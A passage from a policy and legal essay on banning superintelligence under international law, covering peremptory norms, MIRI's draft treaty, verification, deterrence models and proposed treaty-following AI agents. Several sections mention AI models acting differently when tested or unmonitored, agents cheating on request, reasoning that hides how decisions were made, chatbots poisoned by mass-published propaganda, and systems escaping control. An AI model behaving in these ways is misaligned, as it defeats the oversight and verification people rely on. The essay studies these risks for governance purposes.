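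Some advocates want to ban superintelligence only until researchers know how to make it safe. Peremptory status is a poor fit for a temporary ban, because states could lift the ban only by adopting another peremptory norm. A ban worded to cover only uncontrollable AI would avoid this problem, because it would not apply to a superintelligent system that humans could reliably control.

Human control over nuclear weapons is a much better candidate. The rule is narrow, a government can state exactly what it forbids, and no government has an obvious reason to want an exception. The United States and China have both endorsed it, and in December 2025 the General Assembly affirmed it in Resolution 80/23, which Viveros Álvarez counts as welcome progress in *Piercing the Veil*. It would still need wide acceptance as law, and in practice any representative majority would have to include Russia and the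 other nuclear states.

### Does existing law already require action?

Druzin and colleagues argue instead that existing law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, so no new norm is needed. They start from the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not delay preventive measures against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They consider this a general principle of international law and argue that it now extends to any existential risk. They combine it with the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that a state must regulate AI developers even though nobody knows how large the danger is.

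The part about the right to life is stronger. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights, said that states must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private parties. Governments can no longer easily call the danger from AI unforeseeable. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that it could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. But a duty based on the covenant is weakest for China and the United States, where it would matter most, because China has never ratified the covenant and the United States has long denied that it applies outside American territory.

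The precautionary principle is more doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its legal contours. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel declined to settle its legal status, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making it part of customary law. The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion shows that a court can derive demanding duties from general law, but the Court could also rely on climate treaties that nearly every state had joined and on decades of scientific reports that governments had approved. AI has no comparable treaty or body of agreed evidence.

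Even if the argument succeeds, it does not lead to a ban, because a duty to protect life usually requires reasonable measures and leaves governments to choose them. One government might prohibit the largest AI projects, while another might require licences and safety tests, and both could say they had complied. Precaution can also support opposite policies, since a government could reply that slowing AI would delay new medicines or leave its people exposed to a rival that did not slow down.

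The argument makes it hard to defend a state that lets companies develop the most powerful systems with no oversight. Guterres made the political version of this point in September 2026, when he said a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, including from AI threats (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But Druzin and colleagues defend an ordinary legal duty. Its importance would not make it peremptory, for the same reason that the Inter-American Court could not create a peremptory climate norm just by showing that the world needs one.

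### What the norms forbid whatever the tool

The eight listed norms define forbidden conduct, and hardly any mention technology. Viveros Álvarez calls international law "technology neutral" and cites Resolution 79/239, in which the General Assembly affirmed that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law apply to AI throughout its life cycle.

The existing norms already prohibit many uses of AI. A government that uses facial recognition to find members of an ethnic group and kill them, with intent to destroy the group, commits genocide. If it programs drones to shoot every adult in a village, it violates the basic rules of war. An automated interrogation that keeps a prisoner awake for days can be torture, even if no officer enters the cell. An invasion that AI systems plan and robots carry out is still aggression. Two states could not make any of this lawful by treaty, and neither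 could excuse its conduct by blaming the software.

Accidents are harder to fit under the existing norms. If an autonomous weapon killed most of a minority group because of a fault in its training, and no official wanted this to happen, it would not be genocide, because genocide requires intent. The state might still have broken the rules of war by using a weapon it could not direct at military targets. If commanders saw the results and left the weapon running, a court could begin to infer intent.

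The norms also do little to prevent a company from building a powerful AI system and losing control of it, the danger that worries most supporters of red lines. A company is not a state, and losing control of a system is not on the International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms. Building something that could be used for an atrocity does not breach these norms either. If it did, the nuclear powers would already be in breach. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention goes further by forbidding its members to develop biological weapons, with or without AI, but that ban is a treaty rule that the Commission did not include in its list.

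### A treaty that permits air strikes

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a treaty to close this gap. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor training runs above 10²². According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 advanced AI chips into a monitored facility.

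A country outside the coalition could defeat this plan by building superintelligence itself. Article XII therefore lets members take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", on credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons, may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the threat ends. The other members agree not to treat a strike that meets these conditions as aggression and not to impose sanctions in response.

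If a country that never joined the treaty built a huge data centre and the United States bombed it, the strike would be lawful only as self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. The treaty could not bind that country or supply its consent to the strike. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments extend this to imminent attacks. The treaty's Article XII refers to Article 51 but requires only that a state "imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at developing" superintelligence, even if it has no plan to attack anyone.

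The drafters cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. These show that states do use force to stop dangerous technologies, but not that the law permits it. The drafters omit the closest counterexample, Israel's 1981 destruction of an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would produce bombs, which the Security Council unanimously condemned as a clear violation of the Charter. An AI data centre would be even further from an armed attack, because its owners might sincerely believe that their system would be safe.

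Consent could make an attack lawful if the target had joined the treaty. States can invite foreign forces onto their territory, and the African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. Lawyers disagree about whether a government can consent years in advance to an attack it later opposes. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it relied on a 1960 treaty in which Cyprus had accepted that guarantor states had certain rights to act. Cyprus has argued that the treaty would be void if it allowed military force.

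MIRI's draft runs the same risk. MIRI's summary describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have, but the article itself "authorizes" Protective Actions. If Article XII permits only what Article 51 of the Charter already allows, it is lawful but adds little, and a court trying to save the treaty would probably read it that way. If it permits strikes that the Charter forbids, it conflicts with the ban on force. On the view that the whole ban on force is peremptory, the entire treaty would then be void, including its unrelated provisions on chip monitoring and training limits.

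The result is less certain if only the ban on aggression is peremptory. A cyber operation that damaged some chips might not be grave enough to count as aggression. Bombing a data centre is a clearer case, because the UN's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory. The members could not avoid this by agreeing to call it something else. If the strike was a serious breach, their promise not to impose sanctions would also be hard to reconcile with their duty to cooperate in ending it.

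Scher and colleagues have a serious case for including the article. They argue that a ban on superintelligence needs a credible threat behind it, since a single defector could endanger everyone. In their view, states that understood the danger would use force anyway, and similar agreements leave this unsaid. Stating it in the treaty makes it possible to set conditions on the use of force and warns reckless governments in advance. They also see force as the last part of a system meant to make war less likely, which includes inspections, deadlines for answering complaints and a procedure for settling disputes. If they are right that the alternative could be human extinction, it seems perverse to protect a data centre because it has not yet been used to attack anyone.

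The objection is that the attacker would judge the evidence first and face review later. The reviewing body, the Executive Council, would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about software is likely to be harder for outsiders to check than evidence about a weapons factory. The article would also add another excuse for force to those that have already strained the ban, and weaker countries outside the coalition would have the most to fear. Even someone who accepts MIRI's view of superintelligence could reasonably reject a rule that any member might invoke by mistake or in bad faith.

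The drafters could remove much of the legal risk by stating that nothing in Article XII permits force contrary to the UN Charter, and by sending proposed strikes to the Security Council. This could work because the draft already assumes that the United States and China would agree, so only Britain, France and Russia could still veto a strike. The Council can also act fast, as it did when it condemned the invasion of Kuwait on the day it began. But the proposal would fail if the data centre belonged to one of those three countries or to a state under its protection. Members would then have to choose between obeying the Charter and stopping the project, because the treaty could not make the strike lawful.

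## Would the same mechanisms work among rival AI powers?

A prohibition can hold without a central enforcer if other states can see a breach, agree that it is one, have something the violator wants that they can withhold, are willing to withhold it, and will still be able to do so later. Advanced AI could strengthen or weaken the first four conditions. The last is the most worrying, because a state that gained overwhelming power through AI, or lost control of its AI, might leave nobody able to respond.

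### Detection and secrecy

Inspectors have often failed to discover secret weapons programmes. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and that the world learned of the Soviet Union's secret programme from defectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002. The agency can only report violations. Governments can also shut inspectors out, as Russia did in 2022 when it halted inspections under its nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

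AI projects are easier to find in one respect, because training the most powerful models has required huge numbers of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests tracking chips from the factory onwards, putting cameras in data centres, checking suppliers' records and protecting whistleblowers. Inspectors could also question implausible explanations, such as a large AI company's claim that it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. AI systems could search satellite images and trade records faster than human analysts.

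These methods work less well if developers can spread training over many small sites. Whistleblowers and chip tracking might still expose a network of small clusters. But if developers could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would fail.

AI could also replace the people who might reveal a breach. The Soviet programme needed scientists, and some of them defected. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, would be less likely than an official to refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press. It would have no career to protect and no fear of prison. They cite experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. An agent might even break a treaty to benefit its government without being ordered to, and other states could not easily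 tell whether it had been.

Verification also needs governments to cooperate, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes substantial political will. The United States once rejected a verification scheme for biological weapons because it might expose companies' proprietary information, and governments would have similar worries about AI laboratories. Large, declared projects look fairly easy to monitor, but small or fully automated ones could be harder to detect than a weapons factory.

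### Agreeing on what the rule forbids

A limit on the computing power used in training is precise, but it goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less. A ban on dangerous capabilities would last longer, but states would need to agree on how to test for them, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

AI could make rules clearer. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that treaties meant for AI agents could be far longer than existing ones, with separate rules for particular data centres and conditions that apply only if a new technology appears. But an AI system that can apply a 10,000-page treaty can also find its loopholes and write a persuasive defence of almost any conduct. If each government relied on its own system, states could produce better arguments without getting any closer to agreement. They would still need a shared public judgement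 about each case.

### Companies and exposure

Peremptory norms mainly bind states, but private companies build most advanced AI. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) argues that a few firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. He points out that in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, states committed to making their digital laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights.

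Governments still have considerable power over these companies. They can license them, fine them or cut off their supplies, and American export controls have restricted other countries' access to advanced chips. But a government can drop such measures quickly. Chesterman notes that the Biden administration adopted export controls on some advanced models in January 2025 and that its successor declined to enforce them, though it kept controls on chips.

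AI is concentrated in a few firms and countries, which makes a ban easier to enforce if the governments of those countries want one. They could stop most frontier projects with domestic law. But they also have the most to gain from breaching the ban, and their economies increasingly depend on the companies they would have to restrain.

A violator that needs foreign chips is very exposed to punishment, but it may become less so if AI lets it design its own chips, run its factories and replace imports. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a related problem with promises to share the benefits of AI. A country that has fallen behind may doubt that the leader will keep such a promise once the leader no longer needs its help. If it expects the leader to break its promise, it has less reason to accept a ban on catching up.

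### Willingness to punish

Fear of extinction could reduce free riding. In the earlier example, a state lost 10 by punishing and had a 0.1 chance of saving the norm, so joining in was worthwhile only if the state would lose more than 100 from the norm's collapse. Suppose a government values its country's survival at 10,000 and thinks the collapse of an AI ban would bring a 2 per cent risk of extinction. Its expected loss is 200, so it should help to punish. If it puts the risk at 0.5 per cent, its expected loss is only 50, and it will leave punishment to others.

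The number of leading powers also matters. If only two or three states can seriously hurt a violator, each knows that its own decision counts, which makes free riding less tempting. But if there are only two leading powers and one is the violator, only the other can punish it severely.

A government that could punish a breach might prefer to copy it. If one government secretly builds a forbidden AI system, its rivals may think they need one too, and retaliating in kind would mean a second dangerous project.

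Chesterman adds that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis. The League of Nations came after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. He accepts that states sometimes act sooner, as they did to protect the ozone layer. A serious but limited AI accident might persuade governments to enforce a ban, though the first serious accident might not be limited.

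### When a breach disables the punishers

The basic calculation assumed that other states could always punish a violator later. Now suppose that a breach has a chance s of leaving them unable to. The expected loss from each punisher shrinks by a factor of (1−s), so a breach does not pay if

g ≤ (1−s)·k·p·d/(1−d)

With the same values as before (a gain g of 60, a loss p of 1 per period from each of k punishers, and a discount factor d of 0.9), and 20 states available to punish, the results are:

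| Chance that the breach disables the others (s) | Expected loss from each punisher | Punishers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 23, so deterrence fails |

Once s exceeds two-thirds, even all 20 states acting together cannot deter the breach. Deterrence is harder still if the violator also gains from defeating the others. If that gain is worth another 60, the expected gain at s = 0.5 rises from 60 to 90, and deterrence takes all 20 states instead of 14.

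Nobody knows how large s would be for a real AI project. A government with far better AI than its rivals might disable their communications or develop new weapons before they could react. But factories and armies take time to build, and a nuclear power that had lost the AI race could still retaliate with submarine-launched missiles. For s to be high, AI would probably also have to neutralise those forces, or spread beyond anyone's control.

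Loss of control also threatens the violator, so it has a reason to hold back even without the threat of punishment. If a government values its own survival at 1,000 on the same scale, a 6 per cent chance of destroying itself cancels a gain of 60. A government that believed this would not build the system even if nobody else objected. The danger comes from governments that think the risk is much smaller, or that expect a rival to take the risk anyway.

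States can lower s by banning an earlier step. If the rule forbids a large undeclared training run, they may discover the breach before the finished system exists. If s is then only 0.1, eight punishers are enough, and the violator has gained less by the time they act. But earlier steps are more often innocent. A ban on large training runs would stop some useful research, and governments may hesitate to punish a company for a project that has not harmed anyone.

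### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

Peremptory norms cannot physically stop a breach, but Maas and Olasunkanmi propose AI agents that might. These agents would obey a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Two or more states would negotiate the treaty and build its text into the agents they deploy.

Suppose the treaty bans cyberattacks on the parties' power grids, and an officer orders an agent to prepare one. Before acting, the agent would look for articles that the order might breach and consider what they could plausibly mean. If the text was unclear, it could consult other rules of international law or the rulings of a tribunal set up under the treaty. It would then estimate how likely the action was to breach the treaty. If the risk exceeded a level the states had agreed on, the agent would refuse and might suggest a lawful alternative.

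The agent would treat the treaty as a limit on what it may do. If it instead weighed the likely sanctions against the benefits of a breach, it would break the treaty whenever the benefits were greater, as a calculating government would. The proposal therefore does not rely on the threat of punishment to control the agent, though states would still need a reason to keep using agents of this kind.

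AI systems already do some of the legal work well. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in a leading international law competition for students. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the submissions received average to superior scores, although judges found their substantive analysis weaker. Reliability is a greater problem. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and an agent that obeys the treaty during tests may ignore it when it is not being monitored. Maas and Olasunkanmi thought the agents available at the time of writing were too unreliable for direct use.

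Each state would need evidence that the other's agents followed the treaty. Inspectors could compare an agent's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, with those of an approved version. They could also monitor a data centre's energy use for signs of computation missing from the agent's recorded reasoning. The treaty could also require agents to connect regularly to a certified server, which could audit a sample of their legal judgements or block forbidden actions.

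Such checks might be less intrusive than watching everything a government does with its agents. Arms control has often failed because inspections would have revealed military secrets, and Maas and Olasunkanmi hope their proposal would ease that problem. But inspectors can check only the agents they know about, so states would still need to look for hidden data centres. They would also need to trace anonymous attacks to a particular country's agents.

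The agents could interpret the text using the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, under which they would consider a treaty's wording, context and purpose, and how its parties have applied it since. Evidence of how the parties have applied it is easy to manipulate. In 2025 researchers found that a network of websites was publishing up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could similarly flood the internet with false evidence of how governments understood a treaty.

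The parties could avoid some of this by defining key terms in advance, restricting agents to authenticated records and creating a tribunal with the final say. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases. Its rulings could take effect through the agents, whereas the International Court of Justice relies on governments to comply. But a tribunal might drift from what the parties intended and drive some of them out of the treaty. Governments may also prefer agents that choose a defensible reading in their own favour over the most impartial one, and two sets of agents could then follow the same text differently.

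A government could evade the treaty by training a copy of the agent without the restriction, running it in secret or giving the task to people. Ordinary updates would also cause problems, because developers constantly replace their models. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest using the certified server to prevent changes to approved models. They also consider requiring agents that do AI research to make their successors follow the treaty, but warn that this would give the agents access and authority that a misaligned agent could abuse.

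A government could also hand forbidden work to a private company. The treaty could close this gap by making states responsible for every agent operating from their territory, or by requiring domestic laws that restrict private agents. It would also have to cover teams of agents, because twenty agents that were each given a small, apparently lawful part of an attack might all comply.

The proposal could therefore stop a particular agent from committing a breach, but not a determined state. The state would first have to replace its agents, though, which would take time and give other states more chances to notice. This matters most if governments come to rely on AI for most military and police work, because they would have fewer people to use instead. Such agents could also refuse to help build an uncontrollable AI system, but a system that had already escaped human control would probably ignore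 a treaty along with its other instructions.

The agents would not automatically respect peremptory norms either. If two governments wrote a treaty to invade a third country, Article 53 would make it void, but agents designed to follow the treaty's text might still carry it out. If a treaty allowed withdrawal, a state could leave it lawfully and give its agents new instructions. To protect a floor, the agents' designers would need to include the existing prohibitions and keep them in place after a state withdraws.

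### One world authority

A ban that works for ten years may still not bring existential security, a lasting condition in which the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse is low. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of such a catastrophe this century at one in six. Jebari and Adler (2025) calculate in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that if the risk stayed that high in every century, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years would be about 84 per cent.

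Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would greatly reduce the risk of extinction. This system could be a single world state or a close union of countries, as long as it can settle disputes peacefully and end the military rivalry between great powers. Rivalry makes governments careless as well as violent. The Soviet biological programme, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and it accidentally released anthrax in 1979. A world authority could also stop countries from free-riding on others' efforts to prevent disasters.

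The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unification would help this much. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have only around twenty times as much reason to care about human survival as the US government does. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from ending the rivalry itself, even if leaders cared no more than before. This is a good answer for arms races but a weaker one for accidents, since a world government could also build a dangerous AI system by mistake.

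It is also unclear how states would create such an authority. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that they will not peacefully submit to institutions that stronger states can use against them, and that oceans make world conquest impractical. Jebari and Adler think technology is making distance less of a barrier. But if AI helped one state overcome that barrier, the resulting authority might begin as an empire.

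*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of how such an authority could do more harm than good. Suppose terrorists with biological weapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, so creating the government would be a mistake.

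The world government would be the better choice if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent. It could also be the better choice if the risk were 1 per cent in every century, which would add up to nearly 10 per cent over a thousand years. The example still shows that accepting some risk of extinction can be better than preventing it by any means, especially if people cannot undo the world government once it exists.

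Daniel Deudney, a realist scholar whom Jebari and Adler discuss, proposes a way to restrain states without a world government. States would dismantle some of their most destructive weapons, separate others from the people able to use them, and require several independent authorities to approve any launch. Governments could apply the same principle to AI by requiring more than one country to approve the largest training runs. This would restrain the great powers without giving one of them control. However, any participant could block a useful project, and governments would have to trust the system before they had evidence that it worked.

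### Constitutions that AI enforces

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a political order could last indefinitely. A government would train an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad human-level abilities, to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then give the AGI control over the army and police, or build military and police robots that obey the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still have the same aims.

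Two rival countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way, if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AI obeyed it. Forethought thinks that future methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems could make this possible in principle, and that both sides might want some treaties of this kind to avoid war. An AI-enforced ban could stop a breach as it happened, whereas existing law usually responds afterwards. The ban would also survive changes of government, when a new leader might otherwise abandon it.

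But a permanent constitution could preserve its drafters' mistakes, including ones nobody noticed at the time. States can in theory replace a peremptory norm, and they can tolerate a justified breach. An AGI might allow neither. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests postponing irreversible decisions and requiring states to reauthorise major treaties periodically. Expiry dates would reduce the danger of bad rules, but a government that wanted to escape a good rule could wait for it to expire.

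*The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay on constitutions for AGI, also draws on political history to warn against giving one enforcer too much power. Constitutions deter rulers from abusing power partly by dividing it, as the Greek historian Polybius observed of the Roman republic in the second century BC. An AGI enforcer that controlled every soldier and police officer would have no equal to stop it if its designers had misunderstood its goals. This objection is weaker if the AGI enforces only a few bans and several countries have to approve its actions, but an AGI with enough force to stop a great power would still be dangerous.

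### A divided world with strong defence

Some writers think a divided world could become stable if defence were much easier than attack. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes this as plausible for groups that settle different star systems. An attacker would have to aim across light-years, and defenders could surround themselves with protective dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Each group might then keep its territory indefinitely, even against a much richer rival.

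Such a world would allow different ways of life, and no single mistake would decide everyone's future. Aggression would be unprofitable even without law. But secure borders would also protect cruel rulers. Outsiders could not stop a genocide by force, and they might have little to withhold from a self-sufficient ruler. The first groups to claim territory would also have a permanent advantage.

Strong defence may not come soon enough to help on Earth, where countries share an atmosphere and computer networks. A fortified border does little against an engineered virus or an AI system that copies itself across the internet. A divided world would still need common prohibitions against these dangers, and probably some form of mutual control like Deudney's.

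### A norm that may not survive one breach

Existing peremptory norms survive repeated breaches. After the killings in Rwanda and Myanmar, the ban on genocide remained in place to protect other people. A ban on an act that could kill everyone has to work differently, because one catastrophic breach might leave no states to enforce it and nobody to protect.

The required success rate is therefore far higher. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of being broken each year, the chance of at least one breach in a century is about 63 per cent. To keep that below 10 per cent, the yearly chance must be about 0.1 per cent. Conquests have happened roughly once every four years since 1948, and that rate would be disastrous for a ban on an extinction-level act.

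This comparison is too pessimistic if most breaches are survivable. A company might train a forbidden model and shut it down before it did any harm. If each breach had a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, ten breaches would bring a total risk of about 18 per cent. That is a terrible risk, but it would leave states a chance to learn from the early breaches by investigating each failure, and then to tighten inspections and punish those responsible. But a harmless breach could also mislead other governments into thinking the danger was exaggerated.

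Banning an earlier step, as the Biological Weapons Convention does by banning development, gives states the best chance of surviving a breach. The Soviet Union broke that ban for years, and its programme stayed secret until people inside it defected. Humanity survived because nobody started a war with those weapons. A similar ban on AI could give states time to act, but only if they could detect a secret project and stop it before it was finished.
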